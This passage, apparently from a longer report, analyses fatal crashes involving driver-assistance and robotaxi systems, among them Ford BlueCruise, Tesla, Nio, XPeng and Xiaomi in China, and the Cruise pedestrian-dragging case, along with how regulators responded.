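| Cut-out | No | Undetermined |
| Ford driver | Looking mostly at the navigation screen | Impaired by alcohol and probably using a phone |
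| Braking or evasive steering | None | None |
| Detection data | None recorded | Stationary vehicle 0.4 seconds before impact |

In San Antonio, another driver had swerved around the Honda 5 to 15 seconds before the crash, so the NTSB ruled out a cut-out. The module that should have stored the Ford's detections and camera images recorded nothing. Ford suggested that the car had suddenly lost power, although its hazard lights were flashing when police arrived. Without that record, nobody can tell whether the sensors missed the Honda or the software disregarded it.

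The Philadelphia log covers only the last two seconds. It begins with a moving vehicle, probably a Hyundai Genesis that had just swerved around the stopped cars. It then lists no vehicle until 0.4 seconds before impact, when it records a stationary vehicle 49 feet away with a confidence of zero. The NTSB thinks this detection came from the radar, because the camera software never reported a threat. Yet a camera image from one second before impact shows the Elantra about 100 feet ahead.

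The camera had therefore captured the car, and the failure came in detection or later. The log can't show exactly where, because it stores only the vehicle that the software has selected as the one ahead. The radar may have picked up the Elantra earlier and the software may have filtered it out. Stopping from 71 mph under hard braking takes about 183 feet, so the Ford had to start braking about 1.8 seconds before impact. The log also begins too late to show when the Genesis changed lanes, so the NTSB could not decide whether this was a cut-out.

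Both stopped cars were ordinary sights, common models seen from behind, probably with at least some of their rear lights on. At these speeds, Ford's cruise control would not have slowed for any vehicle it had never detected moving, however many images of similar cars its developers had collected. Ford also told the NTSB that it would not expect this generation of emergency braking to reach the confidence level needed to brake in such conditions. Unfamiliarity could still have weakened the camera's detection at night, but the cruise control's rule and the high threshold for emergency braking explain much of the failure without it.

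The NTSB again listed the drivers first in its findings on probable cause. For the San Antonio crash, it also cited the system's inability to detect and respond to the Honda. In Philadelphia, the other factors were the car's speed and Ford's failure to tie BlueCruise to its speed-limiting function. The NTSB also found the eye-tracking easy to satisfy, because a 0.2-second glance at the road reset the distraction timer and the system could not tell whether a driver was watching the road or a phone held in front of it. The system had rated both drivers as attentive in the last five seconds before the crashes.

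NHTSA opened its own investigation of Ford on the day it closed its Tesla investigation, and upgraded it in January 2025. The agency found four more frontal collisions with stopped or slow vehicles or other stationary objects. Two involved Fords with an ordinary hands-on system instead of BlueCruise. Many owners also complained that they had to brake hard because the cruise control had not reacted to a stopped or slow vehicle. NHTSA considers limited detection of stationary vehicles at speed and at night an apparent factor, a more direct focus on detection than in its Tesla findings. The investigation continued into the second half of 2025, when Ford amended answers it had given NHTSA that August.

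Other makers' systems also have trouble with stationary vehicles. In 2018, Euro NCAP found several makers' cars inadequate at handling them, and the openpilot crashes under investigation were also into stopped vehicles. Comparing the makers is harder because they don't all learn of crashes in the same way. Tesla filed 2,439 of the driver-assistance crash reports that NHTSA received up to December 2025, about 85% of the total, but it learned of most of those crashes from data its cars sent automatically. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks later, from the driver's post on an owners' forum.

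### What earlier braking would cost

Makers defend their high thresholds by pointing to the danger of false braking, and Tesla's cars offer some evidence of how great it is. In 2022 NHTSA began investigating complaints that Model 3 and Model Y cars slowed for no reason while cruise control was on. NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026) counts reports covering 25,900 of the 695,000 cars, and no collisions. The cars typically lost 10 to 20 mph over one to three seconds, often on sunny roads with shadows, and drivers overrode the braking with the accelerator. Some of the pattern matched Tesla's switch from radar and cameras to cameras alone in mid-2021. NHTSA closed the case in June 2026, citing the low hazard and a steep fall in complaints, but did not rule out a defect.

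This is evidence that mild false braking is less dangerous than makers fear. It doesn't cover a false emergency stop from 70 mph, which would give a driver close behind far less time to react. But a car could brake mildly when the evidence of an obstacle is weak, and brake fully only when it is strong. Slowing from 70 to 55 mph removes 38% of the car's kinetic energy and would probably make the driver look up.

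The federal braking standard adopted in 2024 will require carmakers to accept more of this risk. From September 2029, most new cars must avoid hitting a stopped vehicle at up to 62 mph, in daylight and at night, and must at least begin emergency braking at up to 90 mph. A car that can just stop from 62 mph has to start braking about 146 feet away. The NTSB calculated that in the San Antonio crash, braking from that distance at 74 mph would have cut the impact speed to about 39 mph, and the estimated risk of serious or fatal injury from 76% to under 1%. But the standard sets no minimum speed reduction above 62 mph and covers only emergency braking, so a carmaker could meet it and still sell a cruise control system that doesn't respond to stopped vehicles at 70 mph.

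## Driver-assistance crashes on Chinese roads, 2016 to 2025

In four fatal crashes in China, as in the crashes at Culver City and San Antonio, a car using driver assistance hit something stationary or barely moving. The cars were a Tesla, a Nio, an XPeng and a Xiaomi. Most of what is known about the four crashes comes from the companies and the press.

| | Handan, 2016 | Putian, 2021 | Ningbo, 2022 | Tongling, 2025 |
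|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | Tesla Model S | Nio ES8 | XPeng P7 | Xiaomi SU7 Standard |
| Obstacle | Road sweeper, partly in the lane | Maintenance vehicle stopped in the lane | Broken-down car and a person checking it | Concrete barrier at roadworks |
| Evidence that assistance was on | Tesla's reported admission in 2018 | Nio's statement | Driver's word | Xiaomi's log |
| Speed | Motorway speed | No official figure; limit 120 km/h | No official figure | 116 km/h, about 97 km/h at impact |
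| Warning before impact | No official figure | No official figure | No official figure | About four seconds at most |
| Official finding | Police held the driver mainly liable | Police confirmed what the car hit | None known | None known |

No court ruling on the cause of any of the four seems to be public.

### Handan, 20 January 2016

Gao Yaning, 23, was driving in the left lane of a three-lane motorway in Hebei province. The car ahead moved into the centre lane and revealed an orange road sweeper straddling the left shoulder. According to The New York Times' *Autopilot Cited in Death of Chinese Tesla Driver* (2016), the in-car video shows no sign that Gao or the car braked.

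This was a cut-out, a situation Tesla's manual warned about. Electrek's *Another fatal Tesla crash reportedly on Autopilot emerges* (2016) points out that, according to the manual, cruise control might not brake for a stationary vehicle, especially above 50 mph when the vehicle ahead moves out of the way. The sweeper's position also made it harder to detect, since a small radar error in direction could place a vehicle half on the shoulder entirely outside the car's path.

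Gao hit the sweeper from behind, and the classifier may have failed to recognize it because the back of a sweeper looks too little like the back of a car. The shortage of side views in Mobileye's training images, which mattered at Williston, doesn't explain this crash. Nobody has published the detection data that could show whether the classifier failed.

It took two years to learn whether Autopilot was on during the crash. Tesla said in 2016 that the damage had stopped the car from transmitting its logs, and that Gao's father, who owned the car, had not provided more information. The father sued in Beijing and asked the court to order a technical investigation. AFP's *China court hears case over Tesla fatal crash* (2016) reports that he wanted Tesla to apologize publicly, pay 10,000 yuan (about $1,500) and stop using the phrase "automatic driving" in its promotion.

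In 2018 Chinese media quoted a lawyer in the case as saying that Tesla had accepted, in light of "substantial evidence", that Autopilot was on, according to CGTN's *Two years on, Tesla admits autopilot mode behind death of Chinese driver*. Gasgoo's *Tesla fatal crash case in China* (2018) adds that Tesla considered the investigation report incomplete and was waiting for the appraisers' final result. The Gasgoo article needs some care because it also wrongly states that the Culver City driver died.

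The police found Gao mainly liable for the rear-end collision under traffic law. They could have reached the same finding if Autopilot had been off, so it doesn't help to identify what failed in the software.

Gao died more than three months before Joshua Brown. In September 2016, Musk was still citing one known death in about 200 million miles on Autopilot. If Autopilot was on when Gao crashed, adding his death would have doubled that rate, so a single missing log could have made a large difference to the published safety record.

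### Putian, 12 August 2021

Lin Wenqin, 31, was driving a Nio ES8 on the Shenhai Expressway in Fujian province with Navigate on Pilot switched on. Systems of this type follow a chosen route on motorways and handle speed, lane changes and slip roads, but the driver must still supervise. Chinese carmakers sell them under several similar names.

Local police said on 18 August that the car had hit a highway maintenance vehicle stopped in the same lane (TechNode, 2021). Nio described the stopped vehicle as a construction vehicle at work.

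The ES8 had far more sensors than Gao's Tesla. InsideEVs lists a three-lens forward camera, four surround-view cameras, five radars and twelve ultrasonic sensors, with a newer Mobileye chip to process the images. Extra radars do little to help detect a stopped vehicle if the software discounts radar returns from stationary objects, but Nio's rules for handling those returns aren't public.

A friend of Lin's released driving data showing that Navigate on Pilot had been on for 44 of the trip's 113 minutes. In Yicai Global's *Nio Denies Tampering With Data of Model ES8 Involved in Fatal Crash*, analysts suggest that Lin may have mistaken the feature for autonomous driving. The figures can't confirm this because they don't show where Lin was looking.

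After the collision, a Nio mechanic cut the car's power, and Lin's family accused the company of tampering with and destroying data. TechNode reported that police had accepted the complaint. Nio replied that it had cut the power to make the battery safe, that no data had been lost, and that it had twice helped police export the data.

The family had reason to distrust the data because an employee of the company under suspicion cut the power. Cutting the power to a damaged battery is sensible, and a wreck is best left switched off anyway, but the family would have had much less reason for distrust if police had supervised the shutdown and recorded each step. No results from the tampering inquiry or the crash investigation seem to be public.

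The crash changed how rival companies described their driver assistance. That same month, XPeng dropped the word "autonomous" and Li Auto dropped "advanced".

### Ningbo, 10 August 2022

An XPeng P7 hit a broken-down car on a motorway in Ningbo, Zhejiang province, and killed a man. He was checking the broken-down car, according to Global Times' *Multiple fatal accidents raise concern over automatic driving loopholes* (2022). TechNode (2022) reports that the P7's driver said lane centring was on and admitted to not watching the road. The admission is more believable than the statement about lane centring because it hurts the driver's own position. Only the car's data could confirm that lane centring was on, and XPeng said merely that it was in contact with the authorities.

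A person standing on a motorway is unusual, but the stopped car alone was reason enough to brake. Experts quoted in Sixth Tone's *Fatal Car Crash Sparks Safety Concerns Over Autonomous Driving* (2022) also focused on stationary obstacles, warning that driver assistance could not reliably detect them.

In an earlier, similar crash in Hunan province, an XPeng car using cruise control and lane centring hit an overturned vehicle after driving more than ten kilometres on a highway. Pandaily's *XPeng Responds to Hunan Car Crash Involving Automatic Driving Functions* reports that the car allegedly gave no alarm, and that the owner's dashcam showed it speeding up just before the impact, as the Tesla did at Culver City. An overturned vehicle is more likely to have been unfamiliar to the system than the upright car in Ningbo. XPeng blamed the driver for not watching the road and taking over in time,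 but that doesn't explain why the car didn't respond.

### Tongling, 29 March 2025

The Xiaomi crash is the only one of the four with a published timeline. Three university students died when an SU7 hit a concrete barrier and caught fire at night on the Dezhou–Shangrao Expressway in Tongling, Anhui province.

According to a Xiaomi statement, translated in Zhitong Finance's *Xiaomi (01810) announces details of the “SU7 high-speed collision and explosion accident*, repairs had closed the SU7's side of the motorway, and traffic had to cross into a lane on the opposite side. The car struck the concrete separating the two directions. Every object in such a scene may be familiar, but a system that only kept to its lane would drive into the closure, because the correct path crosses the median into a lane that normally carries oncoming traffic.

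Xiaomi released part of the car's data two days after the crash. The times below come from Shine and from KrASIA's *Three dead in SU7 crash*.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 22:27:17 | Navigate on Autopilot, Xiaomi's motorway assistance, is on at 116 km/h |
| 22:28:17 | Mild distraction alert |
| 22:36:48 | Warning to hold the steering wheel |
| 22:44:24 | Alert about an obstacle ahead; the car starts to slow |
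| Within a second | Driver takes over, brakes further and steers |
| About three seconds after that | Impact at an estimated 97 km/h |

The driver therefore had at most about four seconds from the alert to the impact, and possibly less, because the log gives only whole seconds. If the car was still travelling at 116 km/h when the alert came, a driver who took 1.5 seconds to react and then braked at 9 m/s² would have needed

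$$32.2 \times 1.5 + \frac{32.2^2}{2 \times 9} \approx 106 \text{ m}.$$

If the car slowed steadily from 116 to 97 km/h over four seconds, it covered about 118 metres, and such a driver would have stopped just in time. If it took three seconds, it covered only about 89 metres, and the same driver would have hit the barrier at roughly 60 km/h. The alert came so late that a one-second difference determines whether even a prompt driver could have avoided the crash.

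The actual driver took over faster than that, but the car slowed by only 19 km/h before the impact. Its average deceleration after the takeover was under 2 m/s², a small fraction of full braking. The driver was also steering around an obstacle in the dark, just after the car had first warned of it.

The published data start with the alert, so they don't show what the perception system had detected before it. The car may not have detected the closure until then, or it may have detected something earlier but scored it too low to act on. Only the full log can show which happened.

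Emergency braking offered little protection here. Xiaomi said in the days after the crash that the function on this model responded to vehicles, pedestrians and two-wheelers, but not to traffic cones, water-filled barriers, rocks or animals, and that this was normal for the industry. Concrete barriers are not among the three covered types either, and road crews use cones and water-filled barriers to close lanes. At a closed lane with no vehicle or person in it, only the motorway assistance or the driver could therefore stop the SU7.

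The car was the base model, which relied on cameras and lacked the lidar of the more expensive versions (Gizmochina, 2025). Lidar can measure a solid obstacle at night without classifying it first, much as Autoware's clustering does. Testing whether lidar would have prevented this crash would require driving both versions at a replica of the closure.

Shen reports in *Xiaomi SU7 crash sparks fire, kills three* that city authorities set up a special investigation team. The team's findings don't seem to be public. In October 2026, 新浪汽车 mentioned the deaths in *雷军再发汽车“安全”宣言*, an item about a safety speech by Xiaomi's chairman, Lei Jun. It noted that the doors could not be opened, but cited no official result. The doors and the fire are relevant to why the students died, but not to why the car hit the barrier.

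This crash is easy to confuse with one in Chengdu in October 2025 that killed the driver of an SU7 Ultra. A forensic report on the Chengdu crash did become public. City News Service's *Xiaomi SU7 Ultra Hit 203 km/h Before Fiery Fatal Crash* (2026) gives the car's speed as 203 km/h three seconds before the collision and 167 km/h at impact. The Chengdu crash involved extreme speeding and provides no evidence about unfamiliar scenes.

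In September 2025 Xiaomi recalled 116,887 SU7s for a software update because, according to OECD's *Xiaomi Recalls Over 116,000 SU7 EVs* (2025), the motorway assistance might not adequately recognise or respond to "extreme scenarios". Nothing else in the records of the four crashes comes as close to naming unfamiliar scenes as a defect. But the phrase doesn't identify the scenes, so it doesn't show that a closed lane was one of them, or that the update changed how the car handles one.

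### The Dongchedi road tests

Four months after the Tongling crash, the car website Dongchedi, owned by ByteDance, worked with the state broadcaster CCTV to stage several such scenes. It closed a motorway and ran 36 cars with Level 2 systems through six dangerous situations. A second round covered nine city situations.

iChongqing gives the average pass rate over all 15 scenes as 35.74%, equivalent to 193 passes in 540 runs if every model ran every scene. In the night-time motorway scene with roadworks and a truck, 47% of the cars avoided danger. When a child ran into the road, 58% stopped safely. No model passed everything, and 15 of the 36 passed none of the motorway scenes. The headline of Electrek's *Chinese real-world self-driving test* (2025) mentions 216 crashes, but 216 is simply 36 cars multiplied by six scenes, which makes it the number of runs.

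Tesla's Model 3 and Model X each passed five of the six motorway scenes, while the next best cars passed three, according to InsideEVs' *Tesla's Full Self-Driving Outperforms Rivals In China’s Toughest Test Yet*. Musk said Tesla achieved this without local training data, which laws barred it from exporting. If he is right, a system can learn much of what it needs for these scenes from roads in other countries. But Musk has an interest in the claim, and a test with one run per scene is weak evidence for it.

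The main weakness of the design is that each car attempted each scene only once. If a car had an even chance of passing each of the six scenes, it would still pass at least five about 11% of the time, so about four of 36 such cars would look excellent by luck. Of the two Teslas, the Model 3 failed the wild boar scene and the Model X failed the roadworks, and repeated runs might well have changed which scenes they failed. Luck is a less likely explanation for the 15 cars that failed every motorway scene.

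Huawei's car alliance, whose brands include Aito and Luxeed, dismissed the exercise as a so-called test and declined to comment further. Dongchedi presented it as public education about driver assistance, and it serves that purpose well enough by showing viewers that a car sold with such a system may not stop. It is a weak ranking of makers. The pass rates also don't measure crash risk, because Dongchedi chose the scenes for their difficulty rather than for how often drivers meet them.

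The China Automotive Engineering Research Institute later tested more than 40 models in over 50 situations, including animals crossing and the vehicle ahead disappearing from the lane. According to GMT8 Press' *62.58%! Domestic intelligent driving has become standard* (2025), the institute concluded that the technology had improved significantly. This is consistent with the earlier result, because a system can improve significantly and still fail most of the hardest scenes.

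Outsiders would now find it harder to repeat Dongchedi's tests. In June 2026 China's internet regulator issued rules requiring anyone who publishes product tests online to use a licensed testing body, name the standard followed and keep the data. The rules also forbid comparing similar products by different methods, according to 李 (2026), in *爆款“小米汽车碰撞测评”视频博主一审判了*. Traceable data would have made Dongchedi's results more useful. But a small outlet may not be able to afford a licensed laboratory, and it also faces legal risks. A court sentenced one video blogger to 20 months in prison over a staged crash between a Xiaomi and another car, finding that the blogger had fabricated claims that damaged the product's reputation.

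### Rare scenes or poor coverage

Road crews sweep and repair motorways every day, and cars break down on them just as often. One driver may seldom meet a diversion onto the opposite side of the motorway, but a fleet meets them constantly. No public count seems to exist, so the figures here are invented. If a car met one diversion every 10,000 km, a fleet of 100,000 cars that each drove 15,000 km a year would meet about 400 a day. The real rate would have to be far lower before a maker could call the scene unforeseeable.

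The makers had foreseen much of this. Tesla's manual warned of the situation that killed Gao. Xiaomi knew its emergency braking didn't respond to certain obstacles, including standard roadworks equipment such as cones. Such exclusions are design decisions, often made to limit false braking, so collecting more recordings of cones wouldn't change them.

Dongchedi's results also suggest that current systems can handle roadworks. About 17 models (47%) passed the motorway scene with roadworks, and only 21 passed any motorway scene, so it must have been among the easier scenes for the better cars. But the staged site was simpler than the Tongling diversion because it included a truck, which most systems are already built to detect.

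Poor coverage therefore better explains the crashes involving the sweeper, the maintenance vehicle and the broken-down car. The Tongling diversion is the most plausible example of an unfamiliar scene, because the road no longer matched its usual layout and the obstacle was not a vehicle. Even there, the car only needed to detect a solid object in its path early enough to stop.

### Rules since April 2025

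On 16 April 2025, 18 days after the Tongling crash, the industry ministry held a meeting with carmakers, attended by nearly 60 representatives. The ministry told the companies not to advertise driver assistance with terms such as "autonomous driving" or "smart driving", and not to use customers as testers of unfinished features. It also told them to update software less often, and to test each update properly and get official approval before sending it to cars already sold.

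The advertising limits address the complaint that Gao's father had taken to court nine years earlier. They may make drivers more attentive, but they don't help a car detect a barrier. The limits on updates stop a maker from rushing out a release that breaks something, but they can also delay a fix after a fatal crash. Makers can still send repairs over the air under the regulator's supervision, as Xiaomi did in its recall that September.

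The national committee for vehicle standards then published a first draft of a mandatory standard in September 2025, and the ministry announced the approved version on 2 July 2026. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Li (2026), *National Standard for Combined Driver Assistance Systems Released*. Combined steering and speed assistance, which the standard covers, is in 70% of new passenger cars in China, and more than 30% have the type that follows a route, according to Gasgoo's *China issues safety requirements for combined ADAS systems in intelligent connected vehicles*.

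The standard, GB 47955-2026, distinguishes between systems that keep to one lane, those that can change lanes, and those that follow a route. Caixin's *China Sets Safety Requirements for Assisted Driving* (2026) lists rules on what the systems must do, how they interact with the driver, what data they record, what safety guarantees makers give, and how makers instruct and train users. The draft published in April 2026 kept the driver responsible while the system was on.

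For crash investigators, the recording rules may matter most. All four cars had Level 2 systems, which most earlier recorder rules do not cover. After the crashes in Handan and Putian, families and companies spent months or years arguing over whether data existed and who had handled them. A required record would end some of those arguments if police can read it without the manufacturer's help.

Emergency braking has a separate standard, GB 39901-2025, which replaces a voluntary one. It becomes mandatory for light vehicles on 1 January 2028, according to *First Mandatory Standard for Automotive Driver Assistance Systems in China*, published by SESEC, a European standards office in China. How much it would help at a site like Tongling depends on which obstacles it requires cars to brake for, since a car that brakes for vehicles, pedestrians and two-wheelers can still hit a concrete barrier.

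## The 2023 Cruise crash in which a pedestrian was dragged

On the night of 2 October 2023, a driverless car in San Francisco hit a woman whom another car had just thrown into its lane. It ran over her, stopped, and then drove on for about 20 feet, dragging her underneath. She survived with severe injuries. Unlike in the Chinese crashes, nobody was in the car to take over. The car belonged to Cruise, a robotaxi company owned mostly by General Motors.

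Most of the evidence comes from two investigations that Cruise paid for and filed with a California regulator (Cruise, 2024). The law firm Quinn Emanuel examined what the company had told officials. The engineering consultancy Exponent reconstructed the crash from the car's video and sensor data. Stanford CIS (2024), a centre for internet law, notes that Exponent is known for working with defendants and that its analysis is heavily redacted. The published timings and speeds are detailed, but much of the information about how the software tracked the pedestrian is redacted.

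### From the crosswalk to the final stop

The Cruise car and a Nissan Sentra were waiting side by side at a red light, with the Nissan on the left. After the light turned green, the pedestrian began to cross on the far side of the junction, against a "Do Not Walk" signal. She walked through the Cruise car's lane and stopped in the Nissan's, where oncoming traffic blocked her way. The Nissan hit her without braking, carried her on its bonnet and roof, and threw her to the right, after which its driver fled.

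The timeline below uses Exponent's figures, plus two early speeds from *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024). Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University who works on automated vehicle safety, read those speeds from Exponent's graphs. Time zero is the moment the Cruise car hit the pedestrian.

| Seconds | Event | Cruise car |
|---|---|---|
| −7.9 | She enters the crosswalk | 5.5 mph |
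| −5.3 | She leaves the Cruise car's lane | 13.5 mph |
| −4.7 | She stops in the Nissan's lane | 15 mph |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph | 17.6 mph |
| −1.17 | She separates from the Nissan | 17.9 mph |
| −0.78 | She lands in the Cruise car's lane, 21.5 feet ahead | 18.4 mph |
| −0.25 | Software commands braking and steering | 19.1 mph |
| 0 | Front bumper hits her | 18.6 mph |
| 0.23 | Left front wheel runs over her | Braking |
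| 1.78 | Car stops | 0 mph |
| 1.83 | Car moves off again, dragging her | Reaches 7.7 mph |
| 3.8 | Traction control reacts as her body resists the car | Still moving |
| 5.8 | Software registers a wheel problem and begins to stop | Slowing |
| 8.8 | Car stops for good | 0 mph |

### Whether the car could have avoided hitting her

Exponent calculated that the car could have avoided the pedestrian only if it had commanded full braking at least 0.78 seconds before impact. Koopman is right that the car could physically have stopped in time, but she landed in its lane at that same moment, so software that responded only to a person in the lane would have had to react instantly. Judging by Exponent's braking times, a command half a second before impact would have cut the impact speed to about 13 mph. The actual command came so late that the car had slowed by only 0.5 mph by impact.

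The car would have had much more room to stop if it had reacted to the Nissan's collision with the pedestrian. It was then about 77 feet from the point where it would hit her, and it needed about 20 feet to stop. Exponent nevertheless concludes that the car's impact with her "may not have been avoidable" even if the software had reacted to the Nissan's collision. This is hard to reconcile with Exponent's own deadline, which was still 2.1 seconds away when the Nissan hit her.

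A human driver would also have had those 2.1 seconds to start braking. Exponent assumes that drivers take 2.0 to 3.0 seconds to respond to an unexpected hazard at night, so only the quickest would have stopped in time. Exponent concluded that a reasonable driver would probably have hit the pedestrian. It added the full braking time to the reaction time, which is stricter than necessary, as was the NTSB's similar calculation for Tempe, but its conclusion still holds for most of the 2.0 to 3.0 second range.

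The pedestrian had been standing in the Nissan's path for almost two seconds before it hit her, so a careful driver in the Cruise car's place might have slowed earlier, even without foreseeing that the Nissan would throw her sideways. Koopman points out that the pedestrian might have run back across the Cruise car's lane if she had seen the Nissan coming.

Koopman also criticises the car for speeding up while the pedestrian was still in its lane. Its speed more than doubled in those 2.6 seconds, because the software predicted that she would be gone when it arrived. California law requires drivers approaching a pedestrian in a crosswalk to take due care and to slow down or take other action as necessary, and Koopman considers the acceleration a potential violation. It may also have greatly reduced the distance available for stopping. If the car had held 5.5 mph until she left its lane and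 then accelerated at the same rate, it would have been roughly 65 feet from her when she landed, instead of 21.5.

Koopman objects that Exponent keeps changing its standard of comparison, treating the car as a highly capable robot when the car accelerates towards a pedestrian because it has predicted a clear lane, and as an ordinary human driver when it brakes late. By the human standard, the initial impact is weak evidence of a defect. The car's behavior after the impact is much stronger evidence, because Exponent says that an alert driver would have noticed an impact and would not have driven on without investigating.

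### How each part of the software failed

The software tracked the pedestrian from 38 seconds before the impact and correctly classified both her and the Nissan. About 4.8 seconds before the impact, the paths it predicted for them became consistent with a collision. But the planning software compared each path only with the Cruise car's own route and did not check whether the pedestrian and the Nissan might collide. More training images of pedestrians or Nissans would not have removed this design limit, because the software had already recognised everything in the scene.

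The Cruise car's tracking of the pedestrian became intermittent within a second of the Nissan hitting her, while she was tumbling over the Nissan's bonnet and roof. The Cruise car last classified her correctly 0.3 seconds before it hit her. It braked because it detected occupied space ahead, not because it was still tracking a person there. Koopman describes the car as "forgetting" a pedestrian whom another vehicle had just hit a few feet away.

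If an unfamiliar scene contributed to the crash, it was most likely the sight of a person tumbling over a car. People are familiar objects, but training data probably contain few examples of them in that position. Fast, irregular movement could also have made the system lose track of the person, even if the detector had learned from many such images. The published analysis doesn't describe the training data or test one explanation against the other.

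Cruise's collision software sorted objects into large ones, such as motor vehicles, and everything else, which it treated as vulnerable road users. So the uncertain label did no harm after the impact, unlike the changing labels in Tempe. The software also estimated which side of the car the object had struck, using the tracking data from just before the impact. By then the pedestrian was so close that the lidar sensors used for this could detect only her raised leg, which was bent towards the next lane. The software placed her beside the car and recorded a side impact.

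Cruise's car was designed to make an emergency stop after a frontal impact with a pedestrian. After a side impact, which Cruise considered less severe, it would instead make an "outermost lane stop", pulling over out of traffic. According to Exponent, the root cause of the dragging was that the car misclassified the collision as a side impact.

The car was already in the outermost lane, so it met the location requirement for this kind of stop. But the stored map mislabelled the edge of the lane, and the software rejected the position. Exponent calls the map error a contributing factor, but its account suggests that correcting either the impact location or the map would have kept the car still. Under the procedure used for the Tempe crash, the finding should include both errors. The map error was unrelated to how unusual the scene was, and could have set the car moving after a more ordinary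 side collision in the same place.

The software also failed to recognise that someone was under the car. Her feet and lower legs were visible to the left wide-angle camera throughout the drag, but the software detected them only briefly and never classified or tracked them. Sensors at the wheels recorded further signs of her. The anti-lock brakes activated as the front wheel ran over her, and traction control reacted later when her body resisted the car's movement. The car stopped because of a mismatch in the wheels' rotation, which the software treated as a mechanical problem. Without that mismatch, the car might have continued for up to 100 feet.

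Missing training data could explain why the camera software did not recognise a pair of legs beside a wheel. It is a less convincing explanation for how the car responded to the wheel signals, because engineers could have written a rule to keep the car still when it had just hit a vulnerable road user and those signals were abnormal.

### Stopping, pulling over and waiting for a person

Pulling over after a collision is a minimal risk manoeuvre, which a driverless car performs by itself to reach a safer state after a fault or crash. Engineers call that state a minimal risk condition. Koopman notes that, despite the name, SAE International's definition requires only a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash, not the lowest possible risk. A stop that is suitable after a sensor fails can be wrong when a person is under the car.

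Cruise's robotaxis had repeatedly blocked traffic and emergency crews in San Francisco, and Koopman suggests that the resulting criticism may have influenced the decision to have the cars move out of the way after a crash. Staying put can also be unsafe. For example, a car that stops on a railway crossing needs to move even if it has just hit something.

In this crash, however, the car waited only 0.05 seconds before moving. Staff at Cruise's remote assistance centre in Arizona connected to the car within about five seconds of the impact, but it was already pulling over. According to a Cruise employee's later notes, one operator had seen the pedestrian land on the bonnet and heard the bumps. Quinn Emanuel could not interview the operator, but if the notes are accurate, a short wait would probably have given someone time to keep the car still.

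In a later article, *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024), Koopman argues that waiting for remote confirmation after hitting a pedestrian would have avoided the dragging entirely. Blocking traffic during the wait seems minor compared with the possible injury. But the car would need a safe default in case the connection failed, and the operator would need to see the area around the wheels.

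Koopman also argues that Cruise removed its safety drivers too early. A safety driver might not have prevented the initial impact, since the operator in the Tempe crash had looked away from the road. But a safety driver would almost certainly have noticed the car running over a pedestrian, and could have stopped the car from moving again.

### Were these events foreseeable?

Kyle Vogt, then Cruise's chief executive, reportedly called the crash an extremely rare event and an "edge case". According to Koopman, Cruise staff also used the phrase "insane hypothetical" when discussing whether the car could have tracked the pedestrian through the collision. Koopman argues that robotaxis will inevitably encounter crashes that other people cause, and must respond reasonably to nearly all of them.

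That argument is sound, but Koopman gives no figures for how often vehicles throw or trap pedestrians. The best available estimate comes from Cruise itself, whose *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) says that a collision with a risk of serious injury could recur with the same collision software every 10 million to 100 million miles on average.

Cruise's cars had driven over five million miles. At the company's estimated rate, the chance of at least one such collision in that distance was between 5% and 39%. The recall covered 950 units of the driverless system. If each unit had been in a car driving an assumed 50,000 miles a year, the fleet would have averaged one such collision every two and a half months at the highest estimated rate and every two years at the lowest, so a company planning to expand should have expected one.

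The estimate spans a factor of ten, and Cruise made it only after the crash. It also covers any collision in which the defect could cause serious injury, not just those in which another car throws a pedestrian into the next lane. But Cruise based it on past driving data and simulations, and completed the underlying review in about three weeks. It could probably have done similar work before the crash if someone had asked what the car would do after hitting a person lying in the road.

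Whether engineers should have planned for this scene depends on how narrowly it is described. The pedestrian's exact path over the Nissan was very rare, and it would be unreasonable to expect engineers to have planned for it. But a person ending up under the car is a much more predictable result of any collision with a pedestrian. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025) counts five collisions between Cruise vehicles and pedestrians, three of which caused injuries. Engineers did not need to predict how someone might get under the car to make it check for a person there before moving.

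### The recall

On 3 October, the day after the crash, Cruise's engineers and safety staff asked whether the company should ground the fleet until it had a quick fix for detecting pedestrians near or under a car. Vogt and the chief operating officer decided the data did not justify a grounding. Driverless operations continued in California until the state suspended the company's permits on 24 October. Cruise paused them everywhere else two days later.

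Cruise filed the recall on 2 November. It had already recalled 300 robotaxis that spring after one hit a bus (Wessling, 2023, *Cruise recalls 300 robotaxis in response to crash with bus*). In the November recall, Cruise defined the defect as the collision software making a car pull over when it should stay still. Cruise said this could happen after a collision with a pedestrian "positioned low on the ground" in the car's path.

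The remedy was an update to the collision software. Cruise said that an updated car would have remained stationary on 2 October. The recall report gives no details of what the engineers changed, and it lists no changes to the prediction software, the tracking of people after a collision or the mislabelled map. The update was therefore aimed at preventing the dragging, and an updated car might still have hit the pedestrian at the same speed.

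NHTSA had opened a broader investigation on 16 October into whether Cruise's cars drove cautiously enough around pedestrians. It reviewed 2,759 reports, of which 1,113 involved a conflict with a pedestrian. The agency closed the case in January 2025, citing the recall and the end of Cruise's operations. It made no finding on whether the cars had generally driven cautiously enough.

### What Cruise told the regulators

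Cruise's failure to disclose the drag was separate from the software's failure. More than 100 employees knew about the drag before the company briefed regulators on 3 October. According to Quinn Emanuel, Cruise planned to play a 45-second video that showed it and to answer any questions. But internet problems disrupted the video, and nobody mentioned the drag when briefing NHTSA or California's Department of Motor Vehicles.

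NHTSA received the full video a few hours later, but Cruise's first two written reports under the Standing General Order omitted the drag, the part of the crash in which the car performed worst. Cruise disclosed the drag in a third report a month after the crash.

Police had also let Cruise take the car back to its premises instead of impounding it, in exchange for a copy of a 14-second video that did not show the pedestrian being dragged. Cruise then retrieved the data itself. As with the Nio in Putian, police supervision would have left less doubt about the data, although there is no evidence that Cruise altered it.

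California's motor vehicle department gave two grounds for suspending the permits. It considered the cars unsafe because of how this one had behaved, and it said Cruise had failed to disclose the pull-over. Koopman thinks the poor disclosure, more than the crash itself, was why operations had to stop. The order doesn't settle this, because the department didn't have to decide whether it would have suspended the permits for the car's behaviour alone.

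Cruise received three penalties in 2024 for what it had failed to report. In June, the California Public Utilities Commission fined it $112,500, or $7,500 for each of the 15 days it withheld information, according to Claims Journal (2024). In September, NHTSA imposed a civil penalty of $1.5 million, according to Chapman (2024). In November, Cruise agreed to a criminal fine of $500,000 and admitted submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation, according to a second Claims Journal article (2024). Prosecutors deferred the case for three years.

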